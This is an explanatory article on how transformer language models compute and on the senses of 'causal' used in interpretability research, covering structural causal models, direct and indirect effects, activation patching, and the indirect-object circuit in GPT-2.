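# Causal models of transformer computation, and what "causal" means in interpretability

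## What is a transformer, and in how many senses is it called "causal"?

A transformer is a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it computes a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers inside, so nobody can tell from the design why a trained model gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out why. Many of their results are causal claims about the inside of the network ("this part produces that behaviour"), but they use "causal" in several quite different senses.

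### One prompt, from text to prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model should continue with "Paris". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word such as "Eiffel" may be split into several. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At each token position, the network keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector, and each layer changes it only by adding to it.

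A layer adds to the residual stream twice. If h is the state of the stream when it enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step (layer normalisation),

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The last token of the prompt, "of", shows why the network needs attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can only predict from the present token,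 so here it could at best predict the words that most often follow "of". To rank "Paris" first, the network needs information about the Eiffel Tower from the early positions, and only attention heads can move it to the last one.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to about four times its length, and the entries of this longer vector are the neurons. The nonlinear function σ then changes each entry, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map.

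After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The architecture alone doesn't determine which of these steps introduces "Paris". GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this research, has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so 1,200 heads and 48 MLP layers could contribute.

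The matrices in this account are weights. Training fixes them, and the network uses the same ones on every prompt. The vectors are activations, which the network computes afresh for each prompt. So a question like "where does the model keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?" is ambiguous. It could refer to the weights that hold the fact permanently, or to the activations in which the fact appears while the network processes a particular prompt.

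Interpretability researchers differ in how much they hope to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural work, which treats the model as a black box and studies its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic work, which examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare the mechanistic aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. One easy way to start is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the city, from a layer's activations. But a successful probe shows only a correlation, because the city may be recoverable from a layer even if nothing downstream uses it there. To learn whether the activation affects the output, a researcher has to change it and see what happens.

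### Structural causal models and interventions

The structural causal model is the standard formal tool for describing what happens when part of a system is changed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define one as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. Running the model means setting the variables that have no parents and then computing the rest in order.

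A patient whom the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes makes a good three-variable example. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, imagines someone who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. Let X be the drug, Z the aspirin and Y the recovery, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The functions are then

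Z = X

Y = X × Z

With X = 1, the model gives Z = 1 and Y = 1, so the patient recovers. An intervention overrides one variable's function and lets the others run. If we replace "Z = X" with "Z = 0" and keep X = 1, Y drops to 0. Unlike observation, the override cuts the link from drug to aspirin, but it leaves the link from aspirin to recovery in place. A doctor who sees that this patient has taken no aspirin can infer that he had no drug either, but she can't infer this if she took the aspirin away herself.

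Neural networks closely fit the definition of a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models this way, with the input as the variables set from outside and the activations and outputs as the variables the model computes. Overwriting an activation and then computing everything after it as usual is therefore an intervention on the causal model. The weights are part of the functions that compute the variables, so editing a weight changes a function and can affect every run, whereas overwriting an activation affects only one run.

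Networks also avoid a problem that causal inference faces in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network under as many different interventions as the computing budget allows, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites as an advantage of the approach. Getting an experimental result is therefore comparatively easy, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what the result is about.

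### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the drug example, Z is a mediator because it lies on a path from X to Y. Pearl's definitions split the effect of a change in X according to whether it passes through Z. Here x₀ is the original value of X and x₁ is the new one, Z(x) is the value the mediator takes when X = x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome when X = x and the mediator is held at z.

- The total effect is Y(x₁, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Change X and let everything follow.
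- The natural direct effect is Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Change X, but hold the mediator at the value it had before.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀, Z(x₀)). Leave X alone, but give the mediator the value it would have taken after the change.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. They don't for Pearl's patient, because the drug and aspirin work only together. The total effect of the drug is 1, since he recovers with it and not without it. The direct effect is 0, because the drug fails when aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero. The indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin does nothing without the drug. Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models, but a transformer is not linear.

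The size of a direct effect also depends on the value at which we hold the mediator. If this patient takes a fixed dose of aspirin whether or not he gets the drug, the direct effect of the drug becomes 1. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect. Researchers who experiment on networks must also choose a value, and can hold a component at zero, at its average, or at its value from another prompt.

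Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models in a study of gender bias. In their example, the model assigns "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they feed in the nurse sentence and set only that neuron to its value on the man sentence. To measure the direct effect, they feed in the man sentence and hold the neuron at its value on the nurse sentence. In a companion experiment, which swapped "she" for "he" in sentences with two candidate referents, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. They also found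 that the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. Additivity can therefore hold in a transformer, but it has to be checked in each case.

Papers differ in what they treat as the cause when they measure an effect. For Vig and colleagues, the cause is a change in the prompt, and a head or neuron is the mediator. In *The Hydra Effect*, the cause is an intervention on a component, and its "direct effect" is whatever reaches the output without passing through later components. An attention head can strongly mediate the prompt's effect and still have almost no direct effect on the output, if everything it contributes goes through later layers.

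### Seven meanings of one word

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that terms such as "mechanism" and "circuit" stand for different quantities in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. Lin and Liu (2026) audited a small, hand-picked sample of ten papers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* and found none with a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. The word "causal" is itself used in several senses.

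| Sense | What the claim amounts to | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal masking | No position reads a later position. | "GPT-2 is a causal language model." |
| 2. Effect under intervention | Changing the component changes the output. | "Overwriting layer 15 lowers the probability of 'Paris'." |
| 3. Necessity | Without the component the behaviour fails, with the rest of the setting held as stated. | "With layer 15 ablated, the model stops answering 'Paris'." |
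| 4. Sufficiency | The component's clean value restores the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run. | "Layer 15's activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt brings back 'Paris' in a run on the Colosseum prompt." |
| 5. Mediation | Part of the effect of a change in the input passes through the component. | "Swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower changes the answer partly by way of layer 15." |
| 6. Causal abstraction | Interventions on a simpler algorithm and the matching ones on the network have matching effects. | "The model identifies the landmark, then looks up its city." |
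| 7. Causally sufficient set | The set of variables leaves out no common cause of two of its members. | "The prompt and all the activations together omit no common cause." |

Causal masking differs from the other senses of "causal" because it is a feature of the architecture and needs no experiment. Hugging Face's documentation page *Causal language modeling* defines a causal language model as one that predicts the next token and can attend only to tokens on the left. The mask enforces this by setting each position's attention to later positions to zero. In a structural causal model, this rules out arrows from later positions to earlier ones, but we can't learn from it which of the remaining arrows matter for a given answer. Causal analysis also applies to networks without the mask. Vig and colleagues ran part of their mediation study on BERT, which is not a causal language model because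 its positions attend in both directions.

The sample claim for sufficiency describes an instance of activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version in which the researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", and then repeats the Colosseum run with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If the network now outputs "Paris", the stored activation was sufficient to produce that answer in that setting.

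A set of variables is causally *sufficient* if it includes every common cause of the variables in it. This is unrelated to the sense in which a component is sufficient, which is that it is enough to produce the output. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which the condition on variables fails. A layer's activations predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. An analysis of only the later layer and the refusal then omits a common cause, and correlations between the two could be misleading. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) uses "causal sufficiency" in the other sense, enough to produce the output, and applies it to a region of inputs. What a model gets right about causes in the outside world and which training data caused a behaviour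 are separate questions.

The sentence "layer 15 causes the answer Paris" can be true in some senses and false in others. If layers 15 and 20 each add enough to the residual stream to produce "Paris" unaided, layer 15 is sufficient, because copying its activation into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris". But it is not necessary, because layer 20 still produces "Paris" when a researcher ablates layer 15. If layer 15 instead contributes only a signal that the answer should be a city, it is necessary, because ablating it ruins the answer. But it is not sufficient, because the Colosseum prompt produces the same signal, so the model still answers "Rome" after the activation is copied across. Layer 15 then mediates none of the effect of swapping one landmark for the other, even though the model cannot answer without it. Either way, the sentence does not describe the algorithm the network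 runs.

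## What does the causal graph of a transformer look like?

A transformer's causal graph is a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. The node at layer ℓ and position i is the state of the residual stream there, h(ℓ, i), and row 0 holds the token embeddings. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, draw the network this way, with token representations as nodes and the network's operations as edges. The layer's two update equations, now written out for a single position, supply all the arrows. Leaving out layer normalisation again,

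h′(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + Σ A(i, j) W_O W_V h(ℓ−1, j)

h(ℓ, i) = h′(ℓ, i) + MLP(h′(ℓ, i))

The sum runs over every head in the layer and every position j up to and including i. A(i, j) is the proportion of a head's attention at position i that goes to position j, and W_V and W_O are that head's value and output matrices. Each node therefore has arrows only from the node directly below it and the nodes to the left of that one.

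### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head has four weight matrices, but Elhage and colleagues point out that they act only in pairs. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads. The score for reading from position j while at position i is

h(ℓ−1, i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h(ℓ−1, j) / √d

where d is the length of a query vector, and the softmax of these scores gives A(i, j). The product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from j once it reads there. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, a head's query-key matrices might make it attend from "of" to "Tower", and its output-value matrices might turn what it finds there into something that favours "Paris". Training could change the second without changing the first.

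A model with no MLP layers shows why the split is useful. If we record every head's attention proportions in one run and hold them fixed at those values in a second, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Everything nonlinear in such a model therefore happens in determining where each head reads.

The split also predicts a particular kind of mistake in one-layer models. The current token affects only how strongly a head attends to an earlier token, and the earlier token alone determines which next words the head makes more likely. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of small trained models.

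In deeper models, an earlier head's output can enter a later head's query, key or value. Changing the query or key alters where the later head reads, and changing the value alters what it copies. A graph with individual heads as nodes therefore needs three edges from each head to every head in later layers.

### One memory block per layer

nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, a blog post for non-specialists, describes the same grid as a computer program. The program is a function that runs once for each token. Its memory is an ordered series of blocks, one per layer, and each block has one cell per token position. The run for position i must take the blocks in order and gets one turn at each, in which it writes to cell i and then reads cells 0 to i. A small transformer has around 10 of these blocks and a very large one 100 or more. The cells hold the keys and values that the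 attention heads use, and engineers call the stored contents of all the blocks the KV cache.

The first layer computes its keys and values before any attention takes place, so those at "Tower" depend only on that token and its position, not on "Eiffel". Keys and values in later layers reflect more computation, but a later token such as "of" has fewer layers left in which to use them. Suppose the residual stream at "Tower" first represents the landmark's city after layer 30 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Layer 31 is then the first layer at "of" that can use this information, which leaves 18 layers, counting layer 31.

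This restriction looks wasteful when the model is generating text, since it has already computed the late-layer results at all the earlier tokens. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) lists it as a weakness of the architecture. According to nostalgebraist, the restriction exists so that training can run in parallel across positions. A training text is complete from the start, so the runs for all its positions can go through the first block together, then the second, and so on. If layer 1 at "of" needed the result of layer 48 at "Tower", the run for "of" would have to wait for the run for "Tower" to finish.

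Information from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the sampled text. During generation, the last layer at one position yields a token, which enters the next column at row 0. A model that writes an intermediate result into its answer can therefore process that result again from the first layer. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each sampled token carries at most 16 bits, while the residual stream at the same position may have thousands of numbers.

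The restriction matters most in tasks where the network must keep updating a state, such as the position of the pieces in a game. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that if each new state depends on the previous one and on the current input, each state has to be computed deeper in the network than the last, until the network runs out of layers. Some tasks avoid this problem because many updates can be combined into a single step. For instance, the network can compute a running total without first computing all the earlier totals.

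### Counting the routes

Information can travel from one node to another by many routes. Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, counted them in *How information flows through transformers*, a 2025 post on X. Anima Labs, a research institute Janus co-founded, hosts a copy.

Take a start point n layers below the end point and m positions to its left, and count from the keys and values at the start to the attention read at the end. The information then passes through n + 1 attention layers. In each of them it can move any number of positions to the right, including zero, and the distances must add up to m. So a route is a way of sharing m positions of movement among n + 1 attention reads. Picture the m positions as dots in a row, with n dividers that mark where one layer's share ends and the next begins. Choosing which n of the m + n places hold dividers fixes the route, so the number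 of routes is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

The essay on the Anima Labs site uses the example of information moving across two positions and up one layer. The information can move two positions in the lower layer, two in the upper layer, or one in each, which gives C(3, 1) = 3 routes. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so its first and last layers are 11 apart, and there are C(21, 11) = 352,716 routes between them for tokens ten positions apart. Between the first and last layers of GPT-2 XL, there are about 10⁸² routes for tokens 1,000 positions apart, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

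Even these figures are too low, because they ignore skip connections. At each of the n MLP layers on the way, information can go through the MLP or bypass it in the residual stream, which multiplies the count by 2ⁿ. This raises the smaller GPT-2 example from 352,716 to about 722 million. The choice of head at each read multiplies the count again.

A large number of routes doesn't mean that much information gets through. All the routes into a node end in one vector of fixed length, and a trained head may give most positions almost no attention. Janus uses the count to argue that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from accessing its own earlier internal states, and treats how models use these routes as a separate question. This seems right, but the essay also suggests that transformers probably experience memory much as people do, and counting routes can't establish that.

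Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a trained model uses such routes. They added a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "programming", to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The conversation's wording was the same with and without the injection, so only the cached keys and values could carry a difference forward. With one prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. The model also often picked the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, although it never identified "cats" or "bread".

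The prompt that produced the 39.9% included a summary of Janus's essay, including its formula. Without the summary, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the question was vaguer, meaningless filler text of the same length worked even better, so the summary's effect may not have come from its explanation. Whether this counts as introspection is disputed, but changing earlier activations altered a later answer without altering the text in between, which is what matters for the causal graph.

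Indirect routes also limit what we can infer from an attention pattern. Even if the attention weight from "of" to "Eiffel" is zero, "Eiffel" may still affect the prediction, because attention can move information from "Eiffel" to "Tower" in one layer and from "Tower" to "of" in the next. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the receiving position explicitly controls only the direct path from a given source. Information that arrives indirectly has already mixed with the contents of the positions in between.

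Some researchers have tried to derive behaviour from the shape of the graph alone. Early tokens lie upstream of more routes than late ones, so they might be expected to have more influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which each token's context converges towards the first token as depth increases. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for an idealised network with H layers, in which every position attends equally to all available positions and there are no skip connections. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, its influence on the end of the prompt is

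(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so every position has equal influence. With two layers, the first 1% of the prompt has about 5.6% of the influence, and with twelve it has about 99.7%. A language model that used only the start of its prompt would be useless, so the trained attention patterns and skip connections must counteract most of this tendency. The paper's description of the effect as a "structural certainty" fits the idealised network better than a trained one.

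### Complete, and still not an explanation

A transformer's prompt and all its activations together form a causally sufficient set of variables, meaning that the set includes every common cause of the variables in it. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs, and the only random step is sampling the next token from the output probabilities. In medicine or economics, by contrast, researchers rarely know whether they have measured every common cause of the things they study.

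But the complete graph explains very little. A GPT-2 with random weights has the same arrows as the trained one, so the arrows can't explain why the trained model answers "Paris". The graph is also enormous. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts the edges between heads, MLP layers, embeddings and logits for prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The average is about 590,000 edges in the smallest GPT-2 and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta.

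A graph that includes the weights fully describes the computation, but it isn't usable. Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer model without MLPs as tables of how each token affects the probability of each possible next token, which in one sense left nothing about the model mysterious. But one table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries, and the researchers compare understanding the model this way to knowing how to query a large database.

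Any readable explanation therefore has to leave nodes out, and this is where hidden common causes come in. Suppose that an early head writes a value U into the residual stream, which is 1 if the prompt names a Paris landmark and 0 otherwise. Two later components, A and B, both read it, and the output Y depends only on B:

A = U

B = U

Y = B

U causes both A and the answer Y, so overriding A does not change Y. If we leave out U and compare A with Y across many prompts, A looks like the cause of Y because the two always agree.

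Some variables can be dropped without this kind of damage. If we drop B instead, we can substitute its function into the one for Y and write Y = U, which is still correct for any intervention on the remaining variables. Dropping U is also harmless as long as the full prompt stays in the model, because we can compute U from the prompt and write A and B as functions of the prompt, but those functions then contain everything the network did on the way to A and B. In practice, researchers usually replace the prompt with a short label, such as which city it concerns, and then anything else that varied between the prompts can act as a hidden common cause.

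The residual stream makes such cases common. A component's output stays in the stream at that position for all later layers unless another component removes it, so most pairs of later components share many upstream causes.

Another approach starts with the full graph and prunes it for one prediction at a time. Ferrando and Voita work backwards from the final node. Each node is a sum of incoming vectors, so they score each vector by how close it is to the sum and discard those below a threshold. This takes about 5 seconds for a task on which an intervention-based method needed 8 minutes, and it recovered most of the heads that earlier experiments had identified. But the score only measures how much of a vector is present in the sum, so a large vector would score highly even if no later layer used it.

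### Rival pictures of the same graph

Researchers also use informal pictures of what flows through the grid. These pictures have the same arrows but lead researchers to expect different experimental results.

Elhage and colleagues view the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information from earlier components to later ones. Each layer reads from and writes to the stream linearly, so multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix shows how strongly the first could affect the second, even many layers apart. On this view, the stream should also be crowded, because halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP layers so far have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If space is that scarce, some components should specialise in clearing information from the stream, and the researchers saw hints of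 this in neurons whose output roughly cancels what they read.

Kerce and Fox (2026) argue in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* that a single channel obscures which component does what, and propose an architecture in which attention updates one stream and the MLP layers update another. Anthropic suggested in July 2026 that a small part of the internal state of its model Claude, which it calls the J-space, has especially strong connections to the rest of the network and serves as a shared workspace. If so, the channel picture needs amending, because components would share some parts of the stream far more than others.

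In a second picture, the residual stream holds a draft of the next token that each layer revises. In slides for a talk, Pavlick (2024) combines this with the idea that attention heads move information between positions while MLP layers add information learned in training. The usual test is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. If the picture is right, the decoded predictions should get closer to the final output with each layer.

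The evidence that layers gradually refine a draft prediction is mixed. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, decodes each layer of the first GPT on "When lions eat humans they get a bad". At the last position, the decoded word is the input word "bad" up to layer 7, then "taste" for four layers, and finally "feeling". That looks more like two jumps than gradual refinement. In the concept-injection experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the decoded probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 and then fell sharply in the last few layers, so later layers can also reverse a draft.

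The third picture is a lookup table. Attention works this way by design, and an MLP layer has the same form if we treat the rows of W₁ as keys and the columns of W₂ as values. (Whether a model stores facts in those values is a separate dispute.) *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses this shared form to trace credit for an answer back to the input tokens. On the Mary and John task, the method gives the correct name the most credit for 97% of prompts in the smallest GPT-2. It also recovers three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each goes through the query, key or value. These results are good evidence that the decomposition tracks real structure, but they come from a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out.

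Klein's own picture is the most restrictive, since it concerns what the architecture can represent. He identifies a data format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged. A set has no order, a list has one, and a tree has more structure than a list. Human language processing, he argues, requires more than lists. In a transformer with a causal mask, the first n columns are the same whatever text follows them. Klein calls this substring invariance, and it means that no arrows in the causal graph point left. He concludes that the residual stream supports lists at most, and that language models model their training text rather than human linguistic abilities.

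Klein's example is a pair of sentences, "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but the column above "fish" has to be identical in both, because the sentences differ only after that word. Later columns can still read from "fish" and hold a revised analysis of the whole sentence. Klein concedes this, but objects that each position would then need to support arbitrarily complex structures, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that. The identical columns don't rule out trees by themselves, so his argument depends on the missing mechanism. Ordinary sentences need only trees of modest size, and a vector of several thousand numbers may well have room for one. An experimenter could look for the revised analysis in the later columns and override it to see whether the model's continuation changes.

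## When is a component necessary for a behaviour, and when is it sufficient?

Whether a component is necessary for a behaviour can depend on the baseline, the value that replaces its output, even within the same network. In the earlier example, layer 15 only signals that the answer should be a city. Setting its output to zero ruins the answer "Paris", so the layer is necessary relative to a baseline of zero. Copying in its output from the Colosseum prompt changes nothing, because that output also signals a city, so the layer is not necessary relative to that baseline.

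A claim that a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour must specify a set of prompts, a baseline and a metric for scoring the output. A component is necessary to the extent that setting it to its baseline value lowers the score in a run on the clean prompt. It is sufficient to the extent that setting it to its clean value restores the score in a run on a corrupted prompt.

### Noising, denoising and ablation

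A common test case is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A convenient metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To corrupt the prompt, a researcher can change the second "John" to "Alice". No name then occurs twice, so little in the prompt favours "Mary" over "John", and the logit difference should be close to zero.

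1. Run the network on the clean prompt, store every activation and record the score.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. For noising, run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored corrupted one and compute everything after it as usual. If the score falls, the component was necessary.
4. For denoising, run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored clean one. If the score recovers, the component was sufficient.

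In ablation, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. Noising is similar but takes the replacement value from a corrupted prompt.

To compare results across prompts, researchers usually rescale the score:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 1 means the patched run does as well as the clean one, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted one. A high value after denoising is evidence of sufficiency, and a low value after noising is evidence of necessity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that neither result implies the other.

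Pearl defined probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for outcomes that either happen or don't. Let X be 1 if the component has its clean value and 0 if it has its baseline value, let Y be 1 if the model gives the right answer, and let Yₓ be the value Y would take if we set X to x. Then

probability of necessity = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

probability of sufficiency = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

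The probability of necessity is the share of right answers given with the component in place that would have been wrong without it. The probability of sufficiency is the share of wrong answers given without the component that would have been right with it. A researcher can estimate both in a network by running each prompt with and without the component and counting these cases.

The conditions matter because models often fail at a task even with nothing removed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the smallest GPT-2 has an accuracy of 79.7% on indirect object identification. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly, and noising one head makes it fail on 20 of those 80. The probability of necessity is then 20/80, or 25%. This calculation excludes the 20 prompts that the model already got wrong, whereas an average score over all 100 prompts would include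 them. The experiments below mostly report average scores.

### OR, AND and addition

Noising and denoising differ most when components act jointly. Suppose the behaviour depends on two heads, A and B, and corrupting the prompt switches both off. In an OR arrangement, either head is enough to produce the answer. Restoring A in the corrupted run (denoising) brings the answer back, but corrupting A in the clean run (noising) does nothing because B still works. In an AND arrangement, both heads are required, so restoring A does nothing while B is still corrupted, but corrupting A destroys the answer.

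| Arrangement | Normalised score after denoising A alone | Normalised score after noising A alone | What follows for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| AND | 0 | 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Equal addition | 1/2 | 1/2 | Partly both |

In Pearl's terms, each head in the OR arrangement has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a probability of necessity of 0, and in the AND arrangement the two values are swapped. A researcher who only noises components one at a time will therefore miss both heads of an OR, and one who only denoises them one at a time will miss both heads of an AND.

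Suppose the clean score is 6 and the corrupted score is 0, with head A adding 4 and head B adding 2. Denoising A gives a normalised score of 4/6, and ablating A leaves 2/6, so A accounts for two-thirds of the score in both experiments. But if B's contribution rises from 2 to 5 when A is ablated, the ablation leaves 5/6. A then appears to matter little, although it still supplies two-thirds of the score in the intact network. The researcher can reveal A's contribution by ablating A while holding B at its clean value of 2, which leaves 2/6 again, or by ablating both heads, which leaves 0.

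The metric can change which arrangement we find. In the version without compensation, A alone gives a logit difference of 4 and B alone gives 2. Either head is enough to put Mary's logit above John's, so if we only measure whether the model picks the right name, the two heads form an OR. But if the word "the" has a logit 5 above John's, and we measure whether "Mary" has the highest logit of all words, both heads are needed, so they form an AND. If we measure the logit difference itself, the two heads' contributions add.

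When components form a chain, a successful denoising experiment may find one cross-section of the circuit and miss everything upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that both words' embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still corrupted, but restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it.

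Researchers use path patching to learn how components connect. It changes what one component passes to a single other component and leaves its other connections unchanged. Suppose A affects the output and B reads from A. Either A acts only through B, or A acts directly and B boosts the signal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, ordinary patching gives the same results for both structures. Path patching can distinguish them because changing the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

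### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model and uses it to explain how the smallest GPT-2 completes the Mary and John sentences. The researchers identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit and sorted them into seven classes, using causal interventions, including path patching, and a lot of manual inspection.

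In outline, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the same repetition by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) then influence where the name mover heads attend. The name mover heads are active at the last token and copy whatever name they attend to, which should be "Mary".

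The two remaining classes make it harder to say which heads are necessary. Negative name movers reduce the score, so removing them improves performance. Backup name movers contribute little until a researcher ablates a name mover, and then they replace much of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of name movers and their backups as an OR arrangement. In such an arrangement, noising a name mover understates its role, as ablating A did when B compensated.

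Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by three criteria, called faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which apply the two notions to sets of heads.

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task by itself. To test this, researchers remove the contribution of everything outside the circuit and check whether the score stays close to the whole network's. If it does, the circuit's components are jointly sufficient for the behaviour, even if no single head is sufficient alone.

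A circuit is complete if it includes everything that matters. Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the whole network to behave alike when we remove any subset K of the circuit's heads from both. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as the OR arrangement shows. A circuit containing only A is faithful, because A produces the answer without B. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still produces the correct answer through B. Other researchers use a simpler test, removing the whole circuit from the network and checking whether the behaviour disappears, which tests whether the circuit is jointly necessary.

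The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. Ablating heads one at a time would make backup heads look unnecessary, so for each head the test looks for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head affect the behaviour.

The original completeness test is hard to carry out because a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared it with the simpler test on circuits found by automated search. With five sampled subsets, the original test gave an incompleteness score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and with 30 subsets the standard deviation was still 0.6. The simpler test had a standard deviation of 0.13. It is more stable partly because it is less strict. A circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour could still react differently from the network when only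 some of its heads are missing.

Negative heads also complicate a faithfulness score. Suppose that A adds 4, B adds 3 and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 6. A circuit with only A and B scores 7, or 117% of the network's performance, so omitting the negative head raises the circuit's score. One remedy is to compare the full output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which penalises any departure from the network's output in either direction. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also penalises differences unrelated to the task.

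Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it. The result applies only to the kind of sentence they tested, so a circuit that is sufficient for "Mary and John" sentences in one format may not be sufficient in another.

### When other layers compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a by-product of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, and found compensation there too.

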